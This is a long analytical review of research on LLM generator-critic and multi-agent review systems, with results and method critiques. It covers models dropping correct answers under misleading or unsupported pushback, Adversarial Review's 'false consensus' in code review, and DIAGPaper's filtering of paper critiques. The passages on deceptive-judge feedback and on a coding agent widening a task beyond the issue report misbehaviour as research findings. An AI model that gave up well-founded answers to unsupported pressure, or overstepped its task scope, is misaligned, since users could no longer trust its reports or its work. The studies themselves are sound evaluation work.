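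The finalization model in the last row is a separate model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and gives the final answer. It raised accuracy but was less selective, nearly tripling the share of right answers that became wrong. Part of the gain probably comes from attempting the question again.

The loss of correct answers was especially high for the 4B model on TRQA, a set of biomedical questions. The full system lost about 29% of the model's initially correct answers, compared with about 5% for the untrained model. Accuracy still rose from 24.4% to 35.5% because three quarters of the first answers were wrong, and the system corrected about 24% of those. At the same rates, revision would lower accuracy for any generator that started above about 45%.

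ReCrit also does not show how a model would treat a specific objection. Its feedback has no content to assess, so the model learns to recheck its own work after a challenge. The method needs questions with known answers, and Xu and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to later work.

### When the feedback is misleading

Critics usually give an argument even when they wrongly object to a correct answer. *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) measured how generators respond to plausible but misleading feedback. In one condition, only correct answers received this feedback, so the fall in accuracy shows how many of them the generator abandoned. After a single round, GPT-4o had abandoned about 45% of its correct answers on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), 58% on GPQA and 63% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The reasoning model o4-mini abandoned about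 3%, 15% and 7%. The generators were told to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted, but this instruction was clearly not enough for GPT-4o.

A stronger critic was also more persuasive when it was wrong. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-32B changed about 30% of its correct answers when it was its own critic and about 40% when GPT-4.1 was the critic. When the misleading feedback cited real web pages, the accuracy of most models fell by more than 50%, though o4-mini was an exception. Ma and colleagues' test did not include this situation. The results suggest that a model that updates readily on good evidence may also accept bad evidence.

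These models are now more than a year old. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven newer models against counterarguments written by language models. The seven models differed widely in how often they abandoned right answers, even when their accuracy was similar. This rate depended more on the model facing the argument than on the model that wrote it, so a developer might gain more from choosing a generator that abandons fewer right answers than from changing the critic.

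Feedback can also persuade without any argument. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers split, with three right and the other three each choosing a different wrong answer, the models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones. When all six agreed on one wrong answer, the models changed 62.9%. Six correct peers had less influence, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% with split peers to 51.5%.

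Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, but their comparison exaggerates the gap. The split group already favoured the right answer, so wrong peers had more room to do harm than correct peers had to help. The questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, used a similar setup to test prompts meant to reduce this influence. They measured how often 23 open models kept a right answer against wrong peers (resistance) and how often they adopted a right answer from correct peers (receptivity). Prompts that demanded an immediate answer did not raise resistance without also lowering receptivity. The strongest published prompt raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3.

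This trade-off is hard to avoid when peers give only their answers, because a wrong answer then looks the same as a right one. A prompt can make the model trust itself more or less, but it cannot help the model judge when to do so. When wrong peers added a one-line reason, their success rate in persuading the model on MMLU rose slightly, from 22.8% to 24.9%, whereas claiming certainty reduced it to 18.6%. A reason that the model cannot check may therefore do little except make mistaken criticism more convincing.

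### Room to reason before answering again

A generator can sometimes supply the missing information by working through the question. Lee tested how much writing this requires. The model chose one of four options, a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model could write a reply of limited length before choosing again. Each rate in the table is a share of either the initially right or the initially wrong answers.

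| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

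With longer replies, the models corrected far more errors, while the rate at which they abandoned right answers changed much less.

The break-even rule given earlier implies that pushback helps only if the starting accuracy is below the correction rate divided by the sum of the correction and yielding rates. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, this threshold rose from about 59% with short replies to 76% with long ones. The model started at 66%, so the same challenge was slightly harmful with short replies but helpful with long ones. Lee also tested OLMo-2-7B on ARC-Challenge, where it started at 76.6%, above its threshold of 74.2%. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points even with long replies, though the fall was within the margin of error.

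The gain is probably larger than it would be in a normal generator-critic loop. Lee read the first answer directly from the model's probabilities, before the model had written any reasoning, so it first worked through the question in the long reply. A generator that has already reasoned carefully has less to gain from being asked again. The models were also small and compressed, and the challenge contained no specific objection.

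Reply length may also affect the trade-off between yielding and updating. Lee trained a classifier on the models' internal states to predict which wrong answers they would correct, then used it to predict which right answers they would abandon. The classifier improved on predictions based on the model's confidence alone when replies were short, but not when they were long. Correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones may therefore seem more closely linked in models that have to answer before they finish reasoning. Ma and colleagues did not vary reply length, so their results can neither confirm this nor rule it out.

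Reasoning helps only if the model can reach the right answer. On MMLU subjects where models could reliably derive the answer, Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning first raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On the harder GPQA questions, and on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, reasoning first improved one at the expense of the other, as the other prompts did. Qu and colleagues had their models reason before both answers, which reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong.

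Commercial models differ in whether they use a challenge to recheck their answer. Huang and Zhang gave six models arithmetic problems and then disputed their answers. Without pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out numerical work in 15% of its replies, but under four of the six civil challenges it did so in 70% to 91%. Of the replies with such work, 85% to 94% ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting only changed answers would not distinguish these behaviours.

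Written reasoning can also make a model less likely to give up a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers with prepared ones. Pushback made the model abandon a right answer 17 to 32 percentage points more often when only the result was shown, but only 4 to 6 points more often when the full derivation was included. A derivation with one planted error protected its wrong answer to a similar degree against plain challenges. In its replies to two such challenges, the model still corrected the flawed derivation 57% and 38% of the time, and abandoned the correct one 6% and 4% of the time. On new problems, however, it was no longer clear that correct derivations had a protective effect.

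## Adversarial Review: a critic that must cite code

Critics, like generators, can yield to pressure. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) describe a critic that found a real bug in a code change, then withdrew its objection when another model confidently disagreed without citing any code. They added an evidence rule that requires one of the two models to cite code to settle any disagreement about an objection. The system's reviews scored higher under the rule, but Qiu and Gill tested it on the same code changes in which they had found the problem.

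### Reviewing the review

The system has three agents. The main agent is the generator, and only it may edit the code. The reviewer reads the code and lists its objections. The critic then checks whether each objection is valid and whether the reviewer missed any bugs. If the critic disagrees with the review, the reviewer revises it, and the two continue until they agree or reach the five-round limit.

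The code does not change during this exchange. Once the review is settled, the main agent edits the code, and the new version goes through the same process. The loop is meant to end only when the reviewer finds no flaws on its first reading and the critic agrees immediately.

Freezing the code keeps the main agent from acting on an objection that the critic is about to refute. With `last_n`, the critic could refute the false complaint about a crash before the main agent added a harmful guard. The critic therefore filters objections, although it can also add its own.

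The stopping rule is strict enough to cause some unnecessary revision. If the reviewer approves correct code and the critic raises a false alarm but then withdraws it, both agents agree that the code is fine. But because they agreed only after a discussion, the code still goes back to the main agent under the instructions, and the main agent may introduce an error.

### Results on programming problems

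Qiu and Gill first tested the system on 105 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, whose developers keep updating it so that models are less likely to have seen the problems in training. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role and checked the final program with hidden tests. The simplest baseline, zero-shot, was a single attempt without review. In another, Self-Refine, the generator critiqued its own code. Other baselines used one or two separate reviewers, followed by a single edit.

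The most elaborate baseline was MARS (Multi-Agent Review System), which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) modelled on academic peer review. An author agent writes an answer, and several reviewers independently accept or reject it, each giving reasons and a confidence score. A meta-reviewer reads all the reviews and makes the decision. If it rejects the answer, it filters the reviews into a summary, which the author agent uses to revise the answer without seeing the individual reviews.

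Wang and colleagues designed MARS as a less compute-intensive alternative to multi-agent debate, in which models exchange and revise their answers over several rounds. With GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, MARS scored 48.3% and used 7,903 tokens per question, while debate scored 47.5% and used 17,083. They tested MARS on exam questions and school maths but not on code. Qiu and Gill adapted it for programming, with three reviewers and at most two rounds.

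| Method | Agents | All 105 problems | 57 hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

The paper's text gives MARS 85% overall and 43 hard problems, but its table gives 82% and 39. The figures above come from the table, which fits the comparisons in the text: a gain of three hard problems over the single reviewer, and a lead of five percentage points for Adversarial Review over MARS.

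That lead is five problems, 91 against 86, and could be due to chance. Even in the best case for Adversarial Review, where it solved every problem MARS solved plus five more, all five differences would favour the same method one time in 16 if the two were equally good. The ten-problem lead over zero-shot is stronger evidence that the whole procedure helps.

It is less clear that the critic caused the improvement, because the one-reviewer baseline allowed only one edit, while Adversarial Review could edit, review and edit again. A comparison with a single reviewer allowed the same number of edits would show how much the critic contributed.

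### Agreement without evidence

Adversarial Review did worse when the task was only to review code. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) contains 350 pull requests from open-source projects, with the comments human reviewers left on them. Kumar tested eight models on a sample of 100, and Qiu and Gill also used 100 pull requests. Their test had no code to edit, so it covered only the exchange between reviewer and critic.

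A judge model, GPT-5.2, matched the system's comments with the human ones. Qiu and Gill scored the matches with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a system makes five comments and one matches one of the three human comments, its precision is 1/5, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.25. A high F1 requires matching many of the human comments without adding many others.

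| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Review, original | 0.457 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Two reviewers | 0.503 |
| Adversarial Review with the evidence rule | 0.533 |

The original version scored lowest of the four methods, below even a single reviewer with no critic. Qiu and Gill illustrate the problem with two pull requests.

On one of them, the reviewer reported one real bug and two or three hedged, speculative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug. A formatting step then turned each objection into a separate comment, and the judge labelled three of the five comments fabricated. The F1 score was 0.250.

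On the other pull request, the reviewer approved the change and the critic objected, raising a bug that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic then agreed with the reviewer, so the review left out the bug. Adversarial Review's F1 score was 0.286, compared with 0.667 for MARS, which caught the bug.

Qiu and Gill call both failures false consensus, which is easy to mistake for independent confirmation because two agents appear to have checked the result. Confirming speculation accepts false alarms, while dropping the bug rejects a valid objection. Dropping the bug is also a case of unsupported yielding, but here a critic yielded.

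Qiu and Gill blame the structure of the exchange. The discussion ends before the limit only if the reviewer and critic agree, so either can end it by giving in. In MARS, the reviewers never have to agree because the meta-reviewer decides. This explanation is plausible, but Qiu and Gill go further and attribute the failure to how agents interact rather than to the quality of the individual agents. Their experiments cannot separate these causes because the reviewer and critic were the same model. *Who Flips?* found that models differ widely in how often they abandon right answers, so another critic might have kept its objection.

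### The three verdicts

The original critic ended each reply with a verdict of agree or disagree. Under the evidence rule, the critic chooses one of three verdicts, and each requires a different response from the reviewer.

| Critic's verdict | When the critic should use it | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Every objection is valid and the critic has nothing to add | Keep all objections unchanged |
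| Disagree, with evidence | The critic can cite code that contradicts an objection | Revise the objection to fit the cited code, or drop it |
| Disagree, with a concern | The critic doubts an objection but cannot cite code against it | Cite code that confirms the bug and keep the objection, or cite code that refutes it and drop the objection |

The prompts in the paper's appendix also allow the critic to raise a concern to request evidence, but not to dismiss an objection. The reviewer must not approve the code merely because the critic called an objection speculative. If the critic names a bug that the reviewer missed, the reviewer must add it to the review, whatever the critic's verdict.

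The rule requires less evidence than its name might suggest. Every version of the reviewer's prompt already asked for line numbers or code snippets. The rule adds a further demand for code only when the critic doubts an objection, so a poorly supported objection goes through if the critic agrees with it. No program checks that the cited code exists or supports the claim. The instructions also do not specify what happens if the reviewer finds neither confirming nor refuting code.

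Citing code is also weaker evidence than providing a witness. A reviewer that wrongly believes `last_n` crashes for large n can still accurately quote `items[-n:]` as the faulty line. Calling `last_n([1, 2, 3], 5)` would show that it doesn't crash, but the agents in this test could only read the code.

The rule could also remove valid objections, because the reviewer must cite code "in the diff" and the evidence for a bug may be elsewhere. Kumar chose the 100 pull requests in his own test so that 40 mainly involved flaws visible in the changed lines, 40 required understanding the surrounding code in the same file, and 20 involved other files that depended on the change. If Qiu and Gill used the same sample, the evidence needed to defend a valid objection may often have been unavailable.

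Giving the agents more code might not have solved this. All eight models Kumar tested scored lower with extracts from related code and tests than with the diff and a summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 0.190 to 0.122 on his overall score, which is not an F1 score. OpenAI found that repository access improved its reviewer, but that model could search for the code it needed and run it, while Kumar's models received extracts that a program had chosen in advance.

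### The two failures under the new rule

Qiu and Gill do not report how the two failed reviews turned out under the evidence rule, but their prompts show what should have happened if the agents followed them.

In the speculative review, the critic should now raise a concern about the hedged objections. The reviewer would have to find code that supports or refutes each objection. This could remove the false alarms while keeping the real bug.

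But that depends on the critic becoming more sceptical. If it agrees with everything again, the reviewer has to keep every objection unchanged. The speculative bug that the critic added is an even harder case, because the reviewer must include it even though the rule does not require the critic to support it with code. The critic also gives one verdict on the whole review, so it can separate this review's real bug from its doubtful concerns only in the explanation above the verdict.

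The new instructions should prevent the bug from being dropped. The critic named something the reviewer had missed, so the reviewer would have to add it. If the reviewer instead treated the objection as a concern, it would have to cite code to refute the objection, and a general argument about the file would not be enough.

The simpler of these two routes does not require anyone to cite code. It needs only the instruction to add missed bugs, which would let in a false bug as easily as a real one. Neither of the two disagreement verdicts quite fits this situation, because both describe problems with an objection the reviewer has already made.

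The rise in F1 from 0.457 to 0.533 cannot be credited to code citations alone, because Qiu and Gill also changed the instructions about including missed bugs and leaving objections unchanged after agreement at the same time. The appendices give the full prompts but do not report how often the critic used each verdict or how many objections the agents kept and dropped. The paper also does not report precision and recall separately, so the improvement could come from fewer false alarms, more valid objections, or both.

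### How far to trust the F1 scores

Qiu and Gill found the failures on SWE-PRBench, rewrote the prompts to address them and scored the new version on the same 100 pull requests. The new prompts may work better on those pull requests than on others. Kumar's dataset contains another 250 pull requests, which could have provided a fresh test.

The sampling error is also unknown, because the paper does not report how much the scores varied between pull requests. The variation was probably large, since the individual scores it mentions range from 0.250 to 0.667. If the difference between two methods on one pull request had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average difference over 100 pull requests would have a standard error of 0.3 / √100 = 0.03. The gain of 0.076 over the original version would then be about 2.5 standard errors, but the lead of 0.030 over two independent reviewers would be one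 standard error. On that assumption, the rule probably improved Adversarial Review on these pull requests, but it may not have made it better than asking two independent reviewers.

Human reviewers miss some issues, so it also matters how an evaluation treats valid comments that no human made. Kumar had the judge label each comment as confirmed, plausible or fabricated. A confirmed comment raises the same issue as a human comment, a plausible one is correct but matches no human comment, and a fabricated one makes a false claim or refers to code that the model was not shown. Kumar does not count plausible comments as hallucinations, but his overall score includes a penalty when they make up more than 70% of a review.

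F1 over matched comments may be harsher. If precision is the share of all comments that match a human one, a valid but unmatched comment lowers the score as much as a fabricated one. Qiu and Gill do not specify how they count plausible comments, but they acknowledge that the benchmark may penalize valid comments that differ from the human review. A filter could therefore raise its score by discarding correct objections that the human reviewers missed.

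The judge's reliability is uncertain. Kumar reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 between the judge's labels and those from a blind check against the same criteria, but the check covered only 30 comments. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabelled 127 comments from another sample, the two judges agreed on 78.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.616.

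F1 scores around 0.5 are also hard to reconcile with Kumar's results. Given only the diff, his best model found 31% of the issues that people had raised. With a recall of 0.31, F1 cannot exceed about 0.47 even if every comment is a match. Four of the five scores in Qiu and Gill's comparison are higher than that. Either their systems found many more of the issues, or Qiu and Gill counted matches more generously. Their comparison between methods may still be fair, but the scores are not evidence that these systems find about half of what human reviewers find.

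### Repairing real repositories

The last test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent has to find and fix each problem, and hidden tests check the result. Qiu and Gill gave the review procedure to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as written instructions, with no program to enforce the steps. They used the original two-verdict version of the procedure, so this experiment does not test the evidence rule.

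Adversarial Review solved 376 issues (75.2%), compared with 358 (71.6%) for zero-shot and 363 (72.6%) for MARS. Chance could account for much of these gaps, because the same agent's score can vary noticeably between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents on this benchmark ten times in each of twelve setups. The gap between the best and worst run of the same setup ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They used other models, so the exact range may not apply to Claude Code, but confirming leads of 3.6 and 2.6 points still requires repeated runs.

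The benchmark has flaws too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of 138 audited problems had faulty tests or descriptions, and that every frontier model tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training.

Planning may explain part of the gain. Under Adversarial Review, the agent wrote a plan covering the root cause, the alternatives it had rejected and the risks of the fix. The reviewer and critic read this plan before the agent changed any code. The instructions for zero-shot and MARS included no such step, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of planning from that of review.

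Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as zero-shot, so each of the 18 additional issues it solved took about as many tokens as 97 zero-shot attempts. Qiu and Gill point out that no method they tested scored higher than Adversarial Review with fewer tokens, but this is true of any method with the highest score, however many tokens it uses.

A fairer comparison would use a similar number of tokens for repeated attempts. In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of the issues in a single attempt and 76.2% in at least one of five attempts. A system would still need a way to pick the successful attempt, so it would probably gain less than this difference. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether review is a good use of the extra tokens.

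### When an accepted objection widens the task

Qiu and Gill describe one issue where review seems to have led to a better repair. In the plotting library matplotlib, clearing a plot could make hidden axis labels reappear, because the operation also erased the settings that kept them hidden. Zero-shot and MARS left that operation unchanged and added code to restore the settings afterwards. Their patches, 45 and 50 lines long, both failed the hidden tests.

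Adversarial Review changed the operation itself so that it no longer erased the settings. Its patch was about 20 lines long and passed. The reviewer first made the same mistake as the other systems, but the critic corrected it immediately. The planning instruction to identify the root cause may also have helped.

Review apparently made the result worse on an issue in astropy, a library for astronomy. The task was to let users write a table with more than one header row, for example one row for column names and another for units. Zero-shot's 24-line change passed the tests. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic did not reject this as outside the task. The main agent then removed a fixed setting, `start_line = 3`, and added a `read()` method. The resulting 32-line patch failed.

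Qiu and Gill call this scope creep, since a plausible concern led the agent to change more than the issue required. Even a valid objection can therefore cause harm if acting on it adds code that can go wrong. The evidence rule would not prevent this, because it requires only that an objection have support in the code, not that the problem belong to the task.

In the astropy case, the reviewer's concern seems to have been valid. A table with one header row has a separator on line 0, the header on line 1, another separator on line 2 and the first data on line 3. A second header row moves the second separator to line 3 and the data to line 4. If `start_line` stayed at 3, astropy's reader would treat that separator as data, and a user could write a table that astropy could not read back correctly.

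Astropy's code now handles the problem similarly. The module in Gibbons's *Source code for astropy.io.ascii.rst* no longer has the fixed setting, and its `read()` method calculates the starting line as two plus the number of header rows. This does not show when the developers made the change or why the agent's patch failed. But it suggests that the agent may have made reasonable changes incorrectly, and that the extra scope was not itself the mistake. Qiu and Gill propose adding a critic that checks whether each change is within scope. Such a critic might have kept this patch small enough to pass, but only by rejecting a valid objection.

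## Reviewing scientific papers: objections that must survive a reply

Under Qiu and Gill's evidence rule, a reviewer has to defend an objection only if the critic doubts it. In *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), every objection gets a reply. Several reviewer agents act as critics, looking for weaknesses in a scientific paper, and another agent answers them as the paper's author. The system drops the objections that hold up poorly against the replies and ranks the rest by severity. The author agent works as a filter rather than a generator, because no model revises the paper.

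### How the author agent replies

One agent reads the paper and writes questions about it, such as whether the reported improvements are statistically significant. Each question goes to its own reviewer agent, which lists the weaknesses it finds and records the category of each and where it appears in the paper.

The author agent then reads the whole paper and gives each objection two grades. The first is for validity: fully valid, partially valid or invalid. The second is for how strongly the paper's content supports the verdict: substantial, moderate, or weak or absent. The reviewer can respond, and the exchange ends in one of three ways:

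- The author agent gives a fully valid reply, with substantial evidence from the paper, and the reviewer cannot counter it.
- Both agents agree that the objection is partially valid and has moderate support.
- The agents reach the limit of three rounds. The system then drops the objection if its combined score for validity and evidence is below 0.4.

"Fully valid" is ambiguous in this description. It describes the objection in the grades but the author's reply in the first stopping rule, where it means that the objection has failed. Zou and colleagues also don't explain how they turn the labels into a number.

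They chose the threshold of 0.4 using records of how real authors edited their papers after review, and treated an edit as a sign that the author had accepted the criticism. As with code review, an edit does not prove that the criticism was valid.

### An objection that failed

The paper's example is a study of language models trained on antibody sequences. A reviewer agent objected that the study had not tried alternative pre-training objectives, meaning other training tasks. The author agent replied that the study explained its choice and supported it with experiments, and that leaving out some alternatives does not make a design poor. The objection's final score was 0.32, so the system dropped it. Zou and colleagues report the reply and the final score, but not what the agents wrote in each round. In total, 12 reviewer agents raised 36 objections to this study, and 14 survived.

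The study apparently did leave out the alternatives. The author agent argued that this was acceptable, which does not show that the objection was false. The filter therefore tested whether the objection was fair as well as whether it was true, and fairness is much harder to check against the text.

### How well the surviving objections matched human reviews

Zou and colleagues tested the system on two datasets. AAAR contains 993 papers with 3,759 human reviews. ReviewCritique contains 100 papers. Area chairs (the senior reviewers who oversee decisions) marked 1,374 passages in the papers' reviews as valid and 364 as invalid. Precision and recall here measure how closely a system's objections match the weaknesses people wrote down.

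| System | Precision, AAAR | Recall, AAAR | Precision, ReviewCritique (valid) | Recall, ReviewCritique (valid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | 50.4 | 44.1 | 49.7 |
| Reviewer2 | 38.4 | 52.2 | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| AgentReview | 38.5 | 40.1 | 44.0 | 39.3 |
| MARG | 44.1 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 47.5 |
| DIAGPaper | 49.4 | 54.9 | 51.2 | 52.3 |

Reviewer2 uses one agent, while AgentReview and MARG use several. The three open models also tested had lower F1 scores than GPT-4o on both datasets. MARG's precision, recall and F1 on AAAR match GPT-4o's on ReviewCritique to two decimal places, so the table may contain a copying error.

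DIAGPaper led on every measure, even though it kept only 40% of its initial objections on average. A filter that only removes objections cannot raise recall, so the high recall probably comes from the number and variety of objections the reviewer agents raised. The exchange may also have helped by making some objections more precise.

Removing the author agent lowered F1 on the valid passages from 50.2 to 45.2, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. But some of that drop may come from poorer ranking, because the author agent's grades for validity and evidence make up half of the severity score. The other half depends on how often area chairs stress that category of weakness. Zou and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately for this test, so we can't tell how many good objections the author agent removed.

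Human reviews are an imperfect standard here too, because they miss some valid objections and include some wrong ones. To address the wrong ones, *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses the discussions between reviewers, authors and area chairs to filter out unreliable reviews.

The passages that area chairs had marked as invalid allow a more direct test, since a good filter should make the system repeat fewer of them. Zou and colleagues divide each system's overlap with these passages by the product of its precision and recall on the valid ones, so a lower score is better. DIAGPaper scored 14.9 and GPT-4o scored 18.8. The paper doesn't report DIAGPaper's overlap before this division, but working backwards gives about 40, compared with 41.1 for GPT-4o. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from matching more valid criticism rather than avoiding invalid criticism.

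### Can a good argument defeat a valid objection?

The author agent both argues against an objection and grades it, so a persuasive but mistaken reply could remove a real flaw from the list. Research on rebuttal-writing systems gives some reason to worry about this. *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (2026) describes the aim of a rebuttal as convincing the reviewer to change their opinion, which is different from finding out whether the reviewer is right. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026) warns that models that write rebuttals directly often fabricate experimental results.

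Reviewer agents may accept rebuttals too easily. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, found that AI reviewers gave way to confident rebuttals that offered no evidence. Human reviewers seem more demanding. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that clarifications backed by evidence were the replies most strongly associated with higher scores, while vague or defensive replies had little effect.

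DIAGPaper has two safeguards. The author agent must draw its evidence from the paper, and the reviewer can reply. But no program checks the evidence, and the reviewer's reply doesn't help if the reviewer concedes too easily, as Qiu and Gill's critic did.

Zou and colleagues don't count the valid objections that the filter removes, but it drops about 60% of all objections, which suggests that some of those are valid. For every dropped objection to be invalid, at least 60% of the reviewer agents' objections would have to be invalid. In ReviewCritique, area chairs marked 21% of the passages from human reviewers as invalid. Reviewer agents may well be less reliable than people, but they would have to be wrong about three times as often.

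The author agent could have replied to all 1,374 valid and 364 invalid passages in the same dataset. The share of each group that survived would have shown whether the filter separates valid passages from invalid ones well enough to be useful.

A small human check covered 50 objections that matched no human review. Three doctoral students judged 88.9% of DIAGPaper's to be valid, compared with 71.4% of GPT-4o's. But Reviewer2 also reached 88.9% without an author agent, and because the check covered five systems, each percentage is based on only about ten objections. Zou and colleagues attribute 71.4% of DIAGPaper's failures to unrealistic demands, such as large additional experiments. An author agent that looks for evidence in the paper can't easily rebut these demands, because the paper doesn't contain the requested experiments.

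### Quoting what is there and searching for what is missing

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check on human criticism in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*. They mainly wanted to make a paper's outcome depend less on which reviewers it gets. As part of that work, they analysed reviews from NeurIPS 2021, an AI conference that had sent some papers to two separate committees.

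A model split the reviews into single claims and rewrote them, where possible, as statements that someone could mark true or false. A request for another experiment, for example, became the statement that the paper reports that experiment. Grok 4.5 then received the reviewer's sentence, the rewritten statement and the full paper, and chose one of five verdicts:

- Refuted: the paper contains what the reviewer said was missing, or contradicts the reviewer. The model must quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper.
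- Valid: the paper lacks what the reviewer said it lacks. The model must list at least three terms that it searched for without success.
- Partial: the paper has related material but not a full answer.
- Out of scope: the paper's text cannot settle the matter.
- Unclear: the model cannot tell.

In one case, a reviewer was surprised that a paper did not mention work by de Haan and colleagues on imitation learning. The model refuted the objection by quoting a sentence from the paper that discussed the work. A program searches the paper for each quotation and downgrades the verdict if the quotation isn't there. This check is useful because *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a few cases in which AI reviewers misquoted a paper or made up a quotation.

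The two verdicts need different evidence because a checker can't quote something that is absent. It can only show that it searched and found nothing. One search is not enough because the paper may use a different term. For example, a search for "ablation" would miss a section called "Effect of removing each component". Requiring three search terms makes such a miss less likely, but the automatic check covers only the quotations, not the searches. Under the more lenient grading instructions in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026), comments about missing content may need no evidence.

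A search can confirm only that something is missing. If a reviewer correctly points out a wrong number in a table or an invalid step in a proof, the verdict will be partial or unclear, because confirming that kind of flaw requires a calculation or a witness such as a counterexample.

The quotation rule is also limited because the program confirms only that the quoted words appear in the paper, not that they answer the reviewer. The instructions reduce this problem by treating a bad explanation as a partial answer instead of a refutation. Under these rules, the objection to the antibody study would probably have survived, because the author agent could have quoted the study's reasons for its choice but not the missing alternatives.

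### How the criticisms were distributed

The model judged 7,747 criticisms of 101 papers. The last column combines the partial, out-of-scope and unclear verdicts.

| Kind of criticism | Number | Valid | Refuted | No clear verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts or requests that the paper can settle | 5,527 | 34.1% | 18.2% | 47.7% |
| Evaluations, such as "incremental" | 1,776 | 13.9% | 6.8% | 79.3% |
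| Claims that depend on other sources | 444 | 24.3% | 8.8% | 66.9% |
| All | 7,747 | 28.9% | 15.0% | 56.1% |

Anyone using this check as a filter has to decide what to do with the 56% in the last column. A filter that passes only the criticisms marked valid would discard every correct complaint about a wrong number or a faulty proof. Blocking only the refuted criticisms would keep those complaints but let through 85% of all criticisms, including any false ones that no quotation could refute.

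The share of refuted criticisms may be too high, because the model read the final published papers and not the versions the reviewers had seen. Authors may have added the missing material in response to the review, and 89.1% of the refuted criticisms were about something missing. But the model could refute a criticism only by finding a passage that contradicted it, which would make the share too low. Liu and colleagues cannot tell which effect is larger.

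They also tested the checker on criticisms with known answers. They took 25 sentences from papers and turned each into a complaint that the paper had left out that point. They checked each complaint against the paper that contained the sentence and against an unrelated one. The model was right in 48 of 50 cases. Real criticisms are harder to check, since the answer is rarely a single sentence that matches the complaint.

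Agreement between reviewers did not predict whether they were right. Criticisms that the other committee had also raised were valid or refuted at almost the same rates as the rest. Area chairs still favored issues that more reviewers had raised. Their decision notes included 5.7% of the issues raised by one reviewer and 56.5% of those raised by three or more, regardless of whether the issue was correct. This is a problem for DIAGPaper's severity score, which depends partly on what area chairs stress.

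### Grading objections that no text can settle

Four in five of the evaluations received no clear verdict. Tests of AI reviewers often avoid criticism that is hard to judge clearly. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), for example, leaves out significance and novelty because they are harder to quantify. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) graded objections on subjects such as ethics and decision theory, which have no answer key and no accepted method for finding answers. They argue that people can often agree on how much an objection damages an argument even if they disagree about the argument's conclusion.

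The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts that take a position. Raters gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

- Centrality: how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique succeeds against those claims.
- Correctness: how much of what the critique says is true.
- Clarity: how precisely a careful reader can tell what it means.
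- Dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing.
- Single issue: whether it keeps to one point.
- Overall: how good it is, all things considered.

Raters start from centrality multiplied by strength when they choose the overall score, because this product estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. One position was that approval voting, in which people can vote for several candidates, is a good system, partly because voters need not be strategic. The critique's counterexample was a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C, but is confident that C will lose. That voter does best to vote only for A. Four raters found nearly everything in the critique correct (0.96 to 1.00), but scored it only 0.27 to 0.35 overall because it didn't address the system's other advantages.

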